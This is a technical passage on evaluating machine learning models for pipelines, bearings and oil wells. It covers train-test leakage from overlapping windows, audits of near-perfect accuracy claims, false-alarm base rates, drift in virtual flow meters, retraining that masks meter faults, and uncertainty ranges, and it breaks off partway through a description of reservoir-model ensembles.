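Models that interpret sensor signals usually work on windows, short runs of consecutive readings. Developers often overlap the windows to get more training examples. A sensor that takes two readings a second for 30 seconds records 61 readings, counting the one at the start. Sliding a ten-reading window along them one reading at a time gives 52 windows (61 − 10 + 1), although only six would fit without overlapping. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten readings.

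If developers put a random fifth of these windows in the test set, there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of a test window's two neighbours is in the training set. A model can then score well by memorising its training data. If developers instead keep the windows in time order, training on the first 42 and testing on the last ten, nine of the ten test windows still share readings with training windows. Splitting the readings before cutting them into windows removes the overlap, but both parts still come from the same half-minute, with the same flow, temperature and sensor error.

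Extra windows from the same person also make a result look more certain than it is. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 windows of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people. Suppose a model classifies 90% of the windows correctly. With 600 independent cases, the standard error of that figure would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 600), or 1.2 percentage points. If the model gets either all of a person's windows right or all of them wrong, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 5.5 points.

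Overlapping windows can make a good result hard to interpret. In *A Deep Learning Model for Leakage Identification in Multiphase Flow Systems*, Ferroudji, Al-Ammari and colleagues (2025) simulated 24 operating scenarios for a pipeline with no leak, one leak or two. Their best accuracy was 71.43% without moving windows and 100% with them. Windows can help because they preserve how the pressure changes over time, but they also produce near-copies of the same data, which can inflate accuracy if they appear in both the training and test sets. Only a split that keeps all of a scenario's windows in the same set can rule this out.

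### An audit of pipeline leak detection

*Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the choice of train-test split affects measured accuracy. The team re-examined a study by Alquennah and colleagues, who had used pressure signals to detect leaks in a pipe carrying both gas and liquid and reported 100% accuracy. Two of the team's six members had also worked on the original study, so those two had no obvious reason to make its result look bad.

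The data came from a six-metre horizontal loop of pipe, about 5 centimetres wide, carrying air and water. Three air velocities and five water velocities gave 15 flow conditions. In each condition, the experimenters recorded the pressure for 30 seconds with no leak, with one small port open and with two ports open. Two sensors, one upstream of the ports and one downstream, produced 45 recordings each. Cutting each recording into 52 windows gives 2,340 per sensor.

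For each window, the model receives eight summary statistics from each sensor, such as the average, the maximum and the slope. It first predicts whether there is a leak, and then whether one or two ports are open. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Suleiman and colleagues first trained the model on earlier windows from all 15 conditions and tested it on later ones, of which it classified 93.3% correctly. They then held out each condition in turn, training on the other 14, and average accuracy fell to 59.1%. The false-alarm rate (the share of leak-free windows classified as leaking) rose from 0.0% to 34.1%, and the share of leaks missed rose from 0.1% to 10.2%.

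The model's 59.1% accuracy reflects two kinds of mistake, misjudging whether there was a leak and confusing one open port with two. By those error rates, the second kind made up more than half of the errors, and the model was right about whether there was a leak in about 82% of the windows. But a model that always raised the alarm would have been right in 67% of them, because two-thirds contained a leak.

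### Separating the split from the inputs

The two tests differed in the model's inputs as well as in how the data were split. Suleiman and colleagues followed the original study in including air and water velocities as inputs for the 93.3% test, but left them out for the 59.1% test. To find out which change mattered, they tried all four combinations of split and inputs.

| Test data | Velocities given | Velocities withheld |
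|---|---|---|
| Later windows from known conditions | 93.3% | 88.4% |
| Conditions held out of training | 62.6% | 59.1% |

Testing on held-out conditions lowered accuracy by 30.7 percentage points when the model had the velocities and by 29.3 when it did not. Withholding the velocities lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in known conditions and by 3.5 in new ones. The two effects are nearly additive, and holding out conditions accounts for about 90% of the total drop of 34.2 points. The highest and lowest accuracies alone would not have shown how much each change contributed. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the effect of holding out conditions, because 14 complete conditions contain about as many windows as the earlier part of all 15.

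Giving a model the velocities is reasonable if the real pipeline has flow meters. In that case, 62.6% is the fairer figure for new conditions.

Accuracy on held-out conditions was low for all nine classifiers, ranging from 39.4% to 61.6%. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have passed over a neural network that scored 58.4%, slightly below the main model, but raised less than half as many false alarms (16.4%) and missed fewer leaks (8.0%).

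### One recording for each case

The experiment's main weakness is that it has only one recording for each combination of flow condition and leak class. If the sensor had a slightly different error during the recording with two open ports, the model could learn that difference instead of the leak. It would still recognise later windows from the same recording, so even the 93.3% doesn't prove that it can detect a leak at a familiar flow.

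Holding out a condition means testing the model on both a new flow and a new recording, and the audit doesn't establish how much each contributes to the drop in accuracy. To separate the two effects, researchers could record every case again on another day, train the model on the first set of recordings, and test it on the second at the same flows.

The figures for all 15 conditions are also uncertain because the downstream sensor's files lacked labels for six of them, which Suleiman and colleagues inferred from the pressures. On the nine labelled conditions, which are the ones in the original study, accuracy was 50.9%. The margins they report, such as ±0.6 points, reflect only random variation in training the model, not how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

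The model relied most on the maximum downstream pressure, which may explain part of the failure. This pressure also rises with the flow, so a level that indicates a leak at one velocity can be normal at another. At two conditions with the fastest water, accuracy was exactly 33.3% in all ten training runs, the score a model gets by giving every window the same label. These conditions lie at the edge of the tested range, where the model has to extrapolate. Recordings at more closely spaced and faster flows might improve the result.

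The test also used a short laboratory loop, whereas a field pipeline can run for kilometres and carry oil, gas and water at changing rates. Suleiman and colleagues warn against using their error rates to judge a real installation without a field study. The audit is good evidence that the original test could not support a claim about new flow conditions, but it does not establish how accurate leak detection would be offshore.

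They repeated the comparison on GPLA-12, a public set of 684 sound recordings from a gas pipeline. The task was to identify which of three pressures the gas was at, not whether there was a leak. With a random split, accuracy was 96.8%. When they held out each of the four combinations of microphone position and background noise, accuracy fell to 35.4%, and to 33.7% without inputs describing the microphone and noise. Chance is 33.3%. This supports the general point about splits but adds little to the evidence on leak detection, because the task was different and there were only four groups.

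### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

Test accuracy can still overstate field accuracy when the test data come from operating conditions held out of training. Bearings support the rotating shafts of pumps, compressors and turbines, and models can detect bearing damage from vibration. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the same physical bearing appears in both the training and test data.

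In such comparisons, holding out some bearings often leaves fewer to train on, so the model may do worse simply because it saw less variety. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by training a model once and changing only the test set. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen signal with a particular fault than to one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for raw vibration signals from three public datasets.

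| Test signals | Paderborn | Ottawa | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings not used in training | 54.3% | 87.3% | 63.2% |
| Training bearings at a different load, speed or fault severity | 86.9% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Later part of the training recordings | 98.6% | 99.9% | 100% |

On the Paderborn data, the model did little better than guessing on new bearings but scored well on bearings it had trained on, even under a new operating condition. The gap was much smaller on the Ottawa data. Each Ottawa bearing appears both healthy and damaged, so recognising a bearing does not reveal whether it is damaged. Also, only the severe-fault signals in the middle row came from training bearings, and the rest of that test set came from new ones.

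An artificial example from the same paper shows that leakage can also make developers choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues gave each of 48 imaginary bearings three measurements related to faults and a unique signature. No method could be right more than 90.3% of the time using the fault measurements alone. A simple linear classifier beat that limit on bearings from its training data, which it could do only by recognising their signatures. It also scored higher than a small decision tree on those bearings, but the tree was more accurate on new bearings once the training data included at least four bearings.

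Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers on bearing faults from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not describe its split. Almost all reported scores above 97%. The sample is small, and strict tests do not always give poor results. The creators of the Paderborn dataset held out whole bearings and reported 98.3% accuracy, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

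### Which mistakes matter most

Leakage sometimes improves a test score only modestly. In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, Shulman (2026) replaced a quarter of a drone model's training windows with windows from the flights used for testing. The error in predicted position after one second fell by about 12%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres. The 95% interval for the difference just included zero, so the experiment did not confirm an effect under the rule Shulman had set in advance. The differences were clearer at half a second and two seconds.

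*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared several types of leakage on up to 2,047 datasets, most of them tabular, with no known links between rows. The table gives the average inflation in AUROC.

| Mistake | Inflation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Using test data to set the scale of the inputs | About 0 |
| Choosing the best of ten models by their test scores | 4.0 |
| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | 4.5 |
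| Training on copies of test records, at a 10% rate | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Shuffling records that have a real time order | 2.3 |

The scaling mistake made almost no difference, although developers often learn to worry about it. Sharma (2026) reached the same conclusion with eight datasets in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*. In that benchmark, using test labels to select input variables added 1.93 points, and copying test records into the training data added 1.52.

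Roth's 4.0 points include a real benefit from choosing a better model, because the honest procedure in the comparison picked one of the models at random. On the largest datasets, this benefit accounted for most of the remaining difference. In a second experiment, choosing among ten starting points added only 1.6 points for random forests (averages of many decision trees) and nothing for a simpler method.

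The figure for shuffled time order comes from only 14 datasets, and the effect was positive in just over half of them. Roth compared shuffled tests with time-ordered ones, in which the model trains on earlier records, predicts the next ones, then adds them to its training data and repeats. Shuffling added about 3 points for an electricity market but nothing for 92 currency datasets, where past prices are little help in predicting future ones.

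Roth's ranking does not apply directly to wells and machines, because most of the datasets had no known groups and Roth tested grouped splits on only one. In the bearing study, testing on bearings already seen in training raised the score by as much as 37 points on the same scale, so grouping deserves attention before the smaller mistakes in the table.

### From error rates to alarms

Even a test on the right conditions does not tell an operator how many alarms will be real, because that also depends on how common leaks are. Let p be the share of windows that contain a leak, m the share of those that the model misses, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is:

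p × (1 − m) / (p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f)

In the laboratory data, two-thirds of the windows contained a leak, so about 84% of the alarms on held-out conditions were true. Leaks are much rarer in a working pipeline. If one window in 10,000 contained a leak, the model would raise on average 0.9 true alarms and about 3,410 false ones (9,999 × 0.341) per 10,000 windows, so only one alarm in about 3,800 would be true. With back-to-back five-second windows, operators would get almost 5,900 false alarms a day.

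If developers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% without missing more leaks, 10,000 windows would produce ten false alarms, and about 8% of all alarms would be true. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 leak-free windows.

An operator could wait for three alarms in a row before acting. If errors in successive windows were independent, the chance of three false alarms would be 0.341³, or 4%. But a model that misclassifies a particular flow may misclassify every window while that flow lasts, so waiting may help much less.

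A low false-alarm rate is also hard to demonstrate. The 15 leak-free recordings in the audit contain 780 windows. If a model raised no false alarms in 780 independent windows, its true rate could be as high as 0.38% (at 95% confidence). If each recording counts as only one independent trial, that upper limit rises to about 18%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent leak-free trials without a false alarm.

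Even a high score on new machines can overstate field accuracy. Vieira and colleagues' best model averaged an AUROC of 93.1% on unseen Ottawa bearings. When set to catch 90% of the faults, it had false-alarm rates of 6.5% to 9.1% for three types of fault and 46.3% for the fourth.

### Choosing what to hold out

Baygin and colleagues advise that, before choosing how to split the data into training and test sets, developers identify what will be new to the model when it is in use. The table applies this advice to energy operations.

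| New in use | Hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well | All data from some wells | A flow model for wells that have no meter |
| Machine | All data from some machines | A fault detector for newly installed pumps |
| Site | Every machine at some sites | A turbine monitor for another wind farm |
| Period | Everything after a certain date | A twin that engineers will keep using on the same well |
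| Operating condition | Every recording at some flows or loads | A leak detector for a pipeline whose flow will change |

A digital twin represents one known asset, so its developers often don't need to hold that whole asset out of the training data. If engineers tune a choke model to each well before using it there, testing it on later data from the same well reflects how it will be used. If they will rely on it at valve openings the well has never used, they also need to hold out data from some openings. If they plan to use a model on new wells next year, they need to test it on wells outside the training data, using records from after the training period.

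Once developers know what will be new, they can set up the test as follows:

1. Split the raw records before cutting windows, choosing input variables or creating synthetic examples.
2. Look for links between the two sides. A vibration sensor can pick up a neighbouring bearing, so Vieira and colleagues recommend holding out groups of nearby sensors or, where possible, whole machines. In a time-ordered test, leave a gap long enough that no window or running average spans the dividing date.
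3. Use the same unit when choosing the model's settings. In the leak-detection audit, Suleiman and colleagues held out whole conditions for the final test but chose settings in one check by splitting individual windows, and they acknowledge that this could make the tuning results too optimistic.
4. Repeat the test with different units held out, and report how much the results vary. In *Expert lithological labels do not improve learning* (2026), a study of marine sediments, researchers held out a different 10% of their boreholes in each of 30 tests, because any single choice of boreholes could be unusually easy or hard.
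5. Keep a final set of units for one last test after all choices are complete. Report false alarms and missed events separately, and calculate the share of true alarms at the rate of events expected in the field.

Holding out whole units can also make a model look worse than it will be. The sediment researchers object that rock in the held-out boreholes may differ from the training rock more than a typical new borehole would. The final model may also do better because developers can train it on all the units, including those they held out. Developers can check for this by training on four, eight and twelve wells and testing each version on the same held-out wells. If the error is still falling at twelve, data from more wells will probably improve the model.

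## Changing conditions and the limits of a model's validity

A model that passes a fair test on new wells or flows can still fail a year later, because the test covered only conditions that engineers had already measured. A model's validation envelope is the set of conditions in which it passed. Drift is a change over time in the asset, its sensors or its operation that makes a trained model less accurate. It can move a well outside the envelope or make the model wrong in conditions where it used to be right.

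### Where the envelope ends

Suppose a well's flow in cubic metres a day is 100 × √Δp, where Δp is the pressure drop across the choke in bar. Engineers who don't know this formula fit a straight line to records from around 16 bar, where the well produces 400:

estimated flow = 400 + 12.5 × (Δp − 16)

The width of the envelope depends on how accurate the estimate has to be. The line is within 5% of the true flow from about 9 to 30 bar, but within 2% only from about 11 to 24 bar. At 4 bar, it gives a flow of 250 when the well produces 200.

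The UK definition of a digital twin requires developers to write down the envelope, but nobody knows the true formula for a real well, so they can't calculate the limits this way. They have to compare the model with well tests, and the envelope covers only the range of conditions tested.

The minimum and maximum of each variable do not fully describe an envelope. Operators usually open a choke gradually as reservoir pressure falls, so the records may cover pressures from 40 to 100 bar and openings from 20% to 80% but include no wide opening at high pressure. If an engineer asks for a prediction at 100 bar and an 80% opening, each value is within its range but the combination is new.

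### Three ways a model can go wrong

*Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In virtual drift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and output stays the same. In real drift, the relation itself changes, so the same inputs lead to a different output. A failing sensor is a separate problem, because the well may not have changed. The table shows how each affects the straight-line model.

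| What changes | Example | Recorded Δp (bar) | True flow | Estimated flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Normal operation | 16 | 400 | 400 |
| Inputs | The reservoir pressure falls | 4 | 200 | 250 |
| Relation | Sand wears the choke, so the flow becomes 110 × √Δp | 16 | 440 | 400 |
| Sensor | The upstream gauge reads 4 bar too low | 12 | 400 | 350 |

Each problem needs a different remedy. The falling pressure requires well tests at low pressures or a better equation, and the worn choke requires retuning the model. Engineers need to repair the faulty gauge rather than retune the model to its false readings.

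Software can detect a change in the inputs without any flow measurement. Hotvedt and colleagues used Hotelling's T-squared test, which compares the average inputs of two periods and allows for how much the inputs normally vary together. Across nine wells, the time to the first detected shift ranged from two weeks to five months.

The two-week figure is weak evidence by itself. At the chosen threshold, the test flags about one reading in 20 even if nothing has changed, and readings arrived less than a day apart on average, so a false detection within three weeks was likely. However, on one of the two wells with the earliest shifts, the test later flagged every reading, which is hard to attribute to chance.

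Testing the inputs cannot detect the worn choke in the table, because the recorded pressure drop is still 16 bar. A flow measurement of 440 would reveal a problem but not its cause, since a flow meter that had started to read 10% high would also show 440. Hotvedt and colleagues believe that changing inputs cause most of the drift in virtual flow meters, but they acknowledge that the two kinds of drift are difficult to separate.

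### Sixty wells on five assets

Virtual flow meters are a good case for studying drift because wells change continually and companies have years of records. Grimstad, Hotvedt and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Virtual Flow Metering*, identify four problems with the data:

1. There are few data. A well without its own meter gets a new flow measurement at most once or twice a month.
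2. The data have little variety. Operators often hold production steady for long periods, and later they open the choke as the pressure falls, so a model has difficulty separating the two effects.
3. The measurements are poor. Instruments are noisy, read too high or too low, drift or stop working.
4. The reservoir changes. Its pressure falls and the mix of oil, gas and water shifts, so future conditions differ from those in the training data.

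One study trained a separate neural network for each of 60 wells, using 66,367 measurements in total. Each network estimates the well's total flow from the choke opening, the pressure and temperature on each side of the choke, and the shares of oil and gas. The study compared an ordinary network with three versions of a Bayesian one, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, so it can give a range for the flow.

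They tested the networks in two ways. For past data, they held out three months from the middle of each well's record and trained on everything before and after, which imitates filling a gap left by a broken meter. For future data, they held out the last three months, which imitates live use. For a given share of the wells, the table shows the average error those wells stayed within. Each range covers the four versions.

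| Share of wells | Error on past data | Error on future data |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4–3.5% | 5.0–6.0% |
| 50% | 4.8–5.9% | 8.9–12.4% |
| 75% | 8.3–9.7% | 15.7–24.1% |
| 90% | 11.5–16.0% | 24.3–40.0% |

Grimstad and colleagues report that the error for the better half of the wells was at most about 4–6% on past data and 8–13% on future data. There is no widely used accuracy standard for virtual flow meters, so they set their own requirement of an average error of 10% or less on at least 90% of wells. The best version narrowly missed this requirement on past data and missed it by a wide margin on future data, where only about half the wells had an average error of 10% or less.

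The requirement is reasonable, since the paper puts the typical error of a physical multiphase meter at around 10%. But the requirement does not come from users, and the accuracy users need depends on the decision they are making.

Errors were lower on wells with multiphase meters than on wells with only separator tests, even though the tests are more accurate. On past data, the median error was 4.1–5.1% for wells with meters and 7.2–9.5% for wells with only tests. Grimstad and colleagues suggest that the quantity of data may matter more than its quality, because the metered wells had over eight times as many measurements. Part of the advantage may also come from the networks reproducing the meters' systematic errors, which, as they note, a test against the same meters can't reveal.

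In 400 trials on 21 wells with plenty of data, adding earlier measurements lowered the error only up to about 600 data points. Records beyond that were typically at least 18 months old.

### Were the models' own ranges right?

A model that loses accuracy is less dangerous if its stated range widens at the same time. Grimstad and colleagues checked how often the measured flow fell within ranges that should contain 95% of measurements. The table gives the result for the median well.

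| Assumed measurement noise | Past, separator tests | Past, multiphase meters | Future, separator tests | Future, multiphase meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 92.4% | 100.0% | 37.5% | 99.5% |
| Learned, the same at every flow | 98.5% | 99.1% | 81.0% | 87.7% |
| Learned, larger at higher flows | 100.0% | 97.2% | 92.3% | 90.0% |

Most of the ranges were too wide on past data, but most were too narrow on future data. The worst figure, 37.5%, probably reflects the accuracy of separator tests. If a developer assumes a small measurement error and fixes it in advance, the range makes little allowance for the model's own errors when conditions change.

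Letting the network learn the noise brought median coverage much closer to 95%, but half the wells had coverage below the median. Only 14 of the wells used separator tests. Grimstad and colleagues recommend using the ranges with caution.

### Updating a model on ten wells

Hotvedt and colleagues tested whether updating models keeps them accurate as wells change. They used 26,743 measurements, taken over more than five years, from ten wells at Edvard Grieg, the Norwegian platform from their earlier work.

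They compared two ways of updating. In periodic batch learning, developers retrain the model on all the data collected so far, here every six months or every two weeks. In online learning, the model estimates each new measurement and then adjusts its parameters slightly to fit it. The table gives the average error across the wells, first with readings from both multiphase meters and separator tests, then with separator tests alone.

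| Model | All readings: 6 months | All readings: 2 weeks | All readings: online | Tests only: 6 months | Tests only: 2 weeks | Tests only: online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 16.8% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 43.2% | 37.1% | 44.3% |
| Neural network for each well | 12.4% | 10.5% | 3.2% | 40.7% | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| Neural network shared by all wells | 8.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
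| Hybrid, network corrects the final estimate | 14.2% | 10.9% | 3.4% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 18.7% |
| Hybrid, network corrects the valve curve | 12.4% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| Physics-based | 18.1% | 15.7% | 4.2% | 21.8% | 20.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 13.7% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 25.7% | 23.3% | 22.4% |

When readings were frequent, online learning cut the average error by 73% compared with updates every six months. With periodic updates, the error rose until the next retraining and then dropped. When separator tests were the only data, frequent updating made little difference, because on most of the wells more than half of the tests came over two weeks apart, so there was often no new data to learn from.

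The 3.7% needs careful reading because Hotvedt and colleagues also tested a benchmark that repeats the last measured flow, and it beat nearly all the periodically updated models. Much of the accuracy of online learning therefore comes from having a recent reading. However, the benchmark can't help operators choose a valve setting, because it predicts the same flow for every opening.

Virtual flow meters often serve as a backup for a physical meter. If the physical meter fails, there are no new readings to update the model with, and the error is likely to rise from 3.7% towards the figures for less frequent updating. The test was also easier than backup use because the researchers calculated the models' inputs for the oil and gas shares from the measured flows. In their first study of the platform, Hotvedt and colleagues refreshed these shares only every 30 days to imitate a company that relies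 on occasional tests.

Online learning also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network fits new data so closely that it loses what it learned before. If a well runs at 60% opening for months, the network may become very accurate at that opening but lose accuracy at 30%. Its recent errors would be small even though its validation envelope had shrunk.

### Does physics help a model extrapolate?

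When data are scarce, the Edvard Grieg results support many engineers' expectation that physical equations keep a model accurate outside its training data, because the laws of physics hold there too. With separator tests alone and updates every six months, the physics-based model's error was about half that of the separate neural networks (21.8% against 40.7%). The results don't support the expectation when readings are frequent, since the physics-based model was then the worst of the six models at the same update interval.

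Average errors do not show how much the results differed between wells. With frequent readings and six-monthly updates, the physics-based model had an error of 5.7% on well 4, compared with 10.4% for the neural network. On well 2, the physics-based model had an error of 35.8%, compared with 16.4% for the neural network. The physics-based model apparently described some wells much better than others with its equations.

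Simulations by Hotvedt and colleagues support the same explanation. Their physics-based model with the wrong valve curve was very inaccurate when the valve moved. A version with the right equations but unknown parameter values had average errors of 1.0 in the test with falling pressure and 0.3 in the test with rising gas, the lowest of all the models in both tests.

In another experiment, noisy flow measurements harmed the hybrid models, which add a neural network to the physics, about as much as the purely data-driven model. Physics doesn't protect a model from faulty data either. The virtual flow meter whose error tripled in the 2026 experiment by Nesland and colleagues was a physical equation with just two adjustable numbers.

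Recent records can help developers choose among trained models, although it is hard to pick the best one before training. In the simulations, Hotvedt and colleagues set aside the last 600 training points to decide when to stop training. Among the four models a developer could have built without knowing the true valve curve, the one with the lowest error on those points also had the lowest test error in both scenarios.

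The errors on those points were still poor guides to the size of later errors. In the rising-gas test, for example, the data-driven model's error rose from 6.9 to 12.7. The test conditions also favoured the method, because the simulated wells kept changing in the same direction and the relation between inputs and flow stayed the same. A sudden change, or a choke worn by sand, could change which approach performs best.

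### Learning from other wells

A model can also make up for a shortage of data on one well by using data from others. A well whose pressure is falling may be entering conditions that are new to it but familiar from an older well. *Multi-task learning for virtual flow metering* (Sandnes, Grimstad and Kolbjørnsen, 2021) tests this idea on 55 wells from four assets. Its model has one neural network shared by all the wells and a few parameters for each well to account for differences such as choke design.

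Each model was tested on measurements taken up to 120 days after its training data. The table shows the average error for the wells on each asset, excluding the largest 5% of errors on each well.

| Neural network | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Asset 3 | Asset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each well | 10.9% | 13.8% | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Shared within the asset | 8.1% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Shared by all 55 wells | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.7% | 4.9% |

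Sharing across wells reduced the error by about a quarter to a half on all but one asset, where separate networks were already accurate. The benefit became clear about six weeks after training, which fits the idea that other wells help when a well moves into new conditions. On asset 2, however, adding wells from elsewhere raised the error, possibly because of negative transfer, in which learning one task harms another.

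Sandnes and colleagues also ran a check that every twin used for advice should pass. They raised the upstream pressure in the model by 10 bar, kept the other inputs fixed and tested whether the estimated flow increased, as it physically should. The separate networks gave the wrong response in 28% of cases, compared with 7% for the network shared by all the wells.

On one well, a separate network had an error of just 2.2%, but its predictions responded wrongly to pressure. Its training data probably contained few cases in which the pressure changed and the choke didn't. Such a model can be accurate while operators follow their usual routine but mispredict the effects of departing from it.

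A shared model can also reduce how many measurements a new well needs. Grimstad, Løvland and Imsland (2023), in *Multi-unit soft sensing permits few-shot learning in virtual flow metering*, trained a network on 60 wells and then adapted it to 20 others by tuning only ten numbers for each. After three measurements, taken at least a week apart, the median error on the new wells was below 5%. In a related experiment, the gain from adding wells to a shared network shrank as the number of wells grew, and was small between 40 and 80 wells.

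This is a strong result for wells with almost no history, but the test covered forecasts only one week ahead, and the study did not compare the network with a baseline that repeats the last measurement. The researchers chose the new wells at random, so the training data may have included neighbouring wells on the same field. A company that opens a field with unusual fluids could get much worse results.

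At Edvard Grieg, the shared network had the lowest average error in every comparison except online learning with frequent readings. The evidence for sharing data is therefore more consistent than the evidence for adding physics. Nearly all of it comes from one Norwegian research community with close ties to Solution Seeker, a company that develops production software. These researchers report their models' failures openly, but tests by other groups on other fields would strengthen the conclusion.

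### Weekly checks and monthly retraining

A workflow at ExxonMobil shows how a company can monitor and retrain a shared model in daily operations. *A Machine-Learning-Based Gas Lift Optimization Workflow for Unconventional Fields* (Miao, Vendetti and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on more than 200 wells in the Bakken, a shale formation in the northern United States. The wells use gas lift, in which operators inject gas to make the fluid lighter so that it flows more easily. Too much gas increases friction and reduces production, so each well has a best injection rate, which changes as the well ages.

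One model covers all the wells. It predicts each well's production for the next week from the previous three weeks of data, fixed properties such as the well's depth, and the planned injection rate. Software runs the model with different injection rates and looks for the combination that produces the most within the compressors' capacity.

Every week, the software compares the previous forecast with the measured production. If the difference is large for several weeks in a row, it alerts the developers. Every month, it retrains the model on the latest data and compares the new version with the old one on test data that neither has seen. The new version replaces the old one automatically if its error is lower.

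Miao and colleagues report an average production increase of more than 5% in a pilot on about 30 wells, and about 7% on about 50 wells optimised since. They don't report how production changed on similar wells that were not optimised, so some of the increase may have other causes.

The weekly check also tests only part of what the model has to do. The forecast starts from last week's production, which is usually close to this week's, so it can be accurate even if the model misjudges the effect of injecting more gas. Comparing the predicted and actual change in production after each adjustment would be a more direct test.

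Slow faults are harder still to catch. If a flow meter loses 1% of its reading every week, it will read about 18% low after 20 weeks. But each forecast starts from the previous faulty reading, so it misses the next one by only about 1%. In a field where production normally declines, the falling readings look like those from an ageing well.

An alert does not identify the cause of a model's errors, so engineers have to investigate. A framework that engineers applied to a malfunctioning oil-refinery model in 2026 examines how the outputs relate to the inputs, whether the data have drifted, where the errors occur and what caused them. For a well, engineers could start by checking whether the errors appear only at unfamiliar pressures, which suggests that the model has reached the limits of its valid range, or began on a particular date, which suggests a repair or a faulty instrument.

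### When retraining hides a fault

Retraining can stop an alert without fixing the problem. Suppose a well produces a steady 1,000 cubic metres a day and its meter suddenly starts to read 900. Each month, developers retrain a simple model that estimates daily production as the average of the latest three months of readings.

| Time | Estimate | Meter reading | Gap between estimate and meter | Error against true flow |
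|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| First month of the fault | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| After one retraining | 967 | 900 | 67 | 33 |
| After two retrainings | 933 | 900 | 33 | 67 |
| After three retrainings | 900 | 900 | 0 | 100 |

When a model is retrained every month on readings from a faulty meter, its predictions match the meter more closely as they become less accurate. A rule that promotes whichever version is closer to the latest readings will therefore choose the new version every month. Developers could test against older data from before the fault, and the rule would then keep the original model. But it would also reject a model that had correctly adjusted to a real fall in production.

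Retraining can also hide a fault in the well itself. If mineral deposits really have cut the flow to 900, the retrained model is accurate but treats the blocked well as normal. Engineers who watch only the model's error will see no reason to clean the well. In a physics-based model, the loss would show up as a lower flow coefficient.

One precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and run it alongside the current one. After three retrainings, the copy would still estimate 1,000 and the current model 900. The copy will also become less accurate as the reservoir changes, so a gap between the two estimates is a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault.

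Developers can also remove suspect readings before retraining, as Nesland and colleagues did with a language model. But their simulated wells had constant reservoir pressure and fluid composition, so the experiment can't show whether such a filter would mistake a declining reservoir for a fault and delete the data most needed for retraining.

A second model can provide another check. *Soft Sensor for Bottom-Hole Pressure Estimation in Petroleum Wells* (2026) proposes detecting errors by continuously comparing a model's estimate of the pressure at the bottom of the well with the gauge's reading. The method applies only to steady flow, and it would lose its value if developers kept retraining the model on readings from a failing gauge.

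The most direct check is to run a separator test before replacing the old model with a retrained one. If the test gives 1,000, the meter is probably faulty, and the engineers should repair it, discard the false readings and keep the original model. If the test gives 900, the retrained model's flow estimate is correct, and they should find out why the well has lost a tenth of its production.

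## Uncertainty ranges and whether they can be relied on

Even a model that engineers check and retrain carefully makes errors, so its estimates need ranges that show how large the errors are likely to be. These ranges are often too narrow. Ranges for Norwegian oil fields contained about half of the outcomes instead of the intended 80%, and those for virtual flow meters mostly became too narrow on future data. A common reason is that the method used to calculate a range accounts for only some sources of error.

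### Noise, lack of knowledge and a wrong model

Suppose engineers test a well ten times at the same valve opening, and the results average 1,000 cubic metres a day with a standard deviation of 50. This scatter is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. However many tests the engineers run, the next result will still vary by about 50. The average is also uncertain, by about 50 ÷ √10, or 16 cubic metres a day, because they have only ten results. This is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, and 1,000 tests would cut it to about 1.6.

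A model with the wrong structure makes errors that more data of the same kind cannot remove. For example, the straight line fitted to flows at a pressure drop of around 16 bar predicted 250 cubic metres a day at 4 bar, but the well produced 200. A thousand more tests at 16 bar would determine the line's position almost exactly and shrink its stated range, but its estimate at 4 bar would still be about 250, so the model would be more overconfident.

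The table shows which of these errors common methods allow for.

| Method | Source of the range | Noise | Lack of knowledge | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | A model learns values such as P10 and P90 directly | Yes | No | Only errors visible in the training data |
| Bootstrap | Developers refit a model to random resamples of its data | Only if they add it | Yes | No |
| Bayesian neural network | Each weight has a probability distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
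| Ensemble of reservoir models | Engineers tune many models to the same history | In the measurements | For the parameters they vary | Only if they add an error term |
| Conformal prediction | The model's own past errors | Yes | Yes | In conditions like those of the past errors |

Conformal prediction accounts for the most sources of error because it calculates its ranges from the errors the model made, whatever their cause. For the same reason, engineers can't use it to identify which cause to work on.

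### Updating an ensemble of reservoir models

Many different reservoir models can match the same production history. Engineers therefore often tune a whole group of them, called an ensemble, and take the forecast range from how much the models' forecasts differ. A common method works as follows:

1. Create perhaps 100 models by drawing permeabilities, porosities and other uncertain parameters from plausible ranges.
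2. Simulate the field's past production with every model.
3. Calculate how closely each parameter varies with each simulated measurement across the ensemble.
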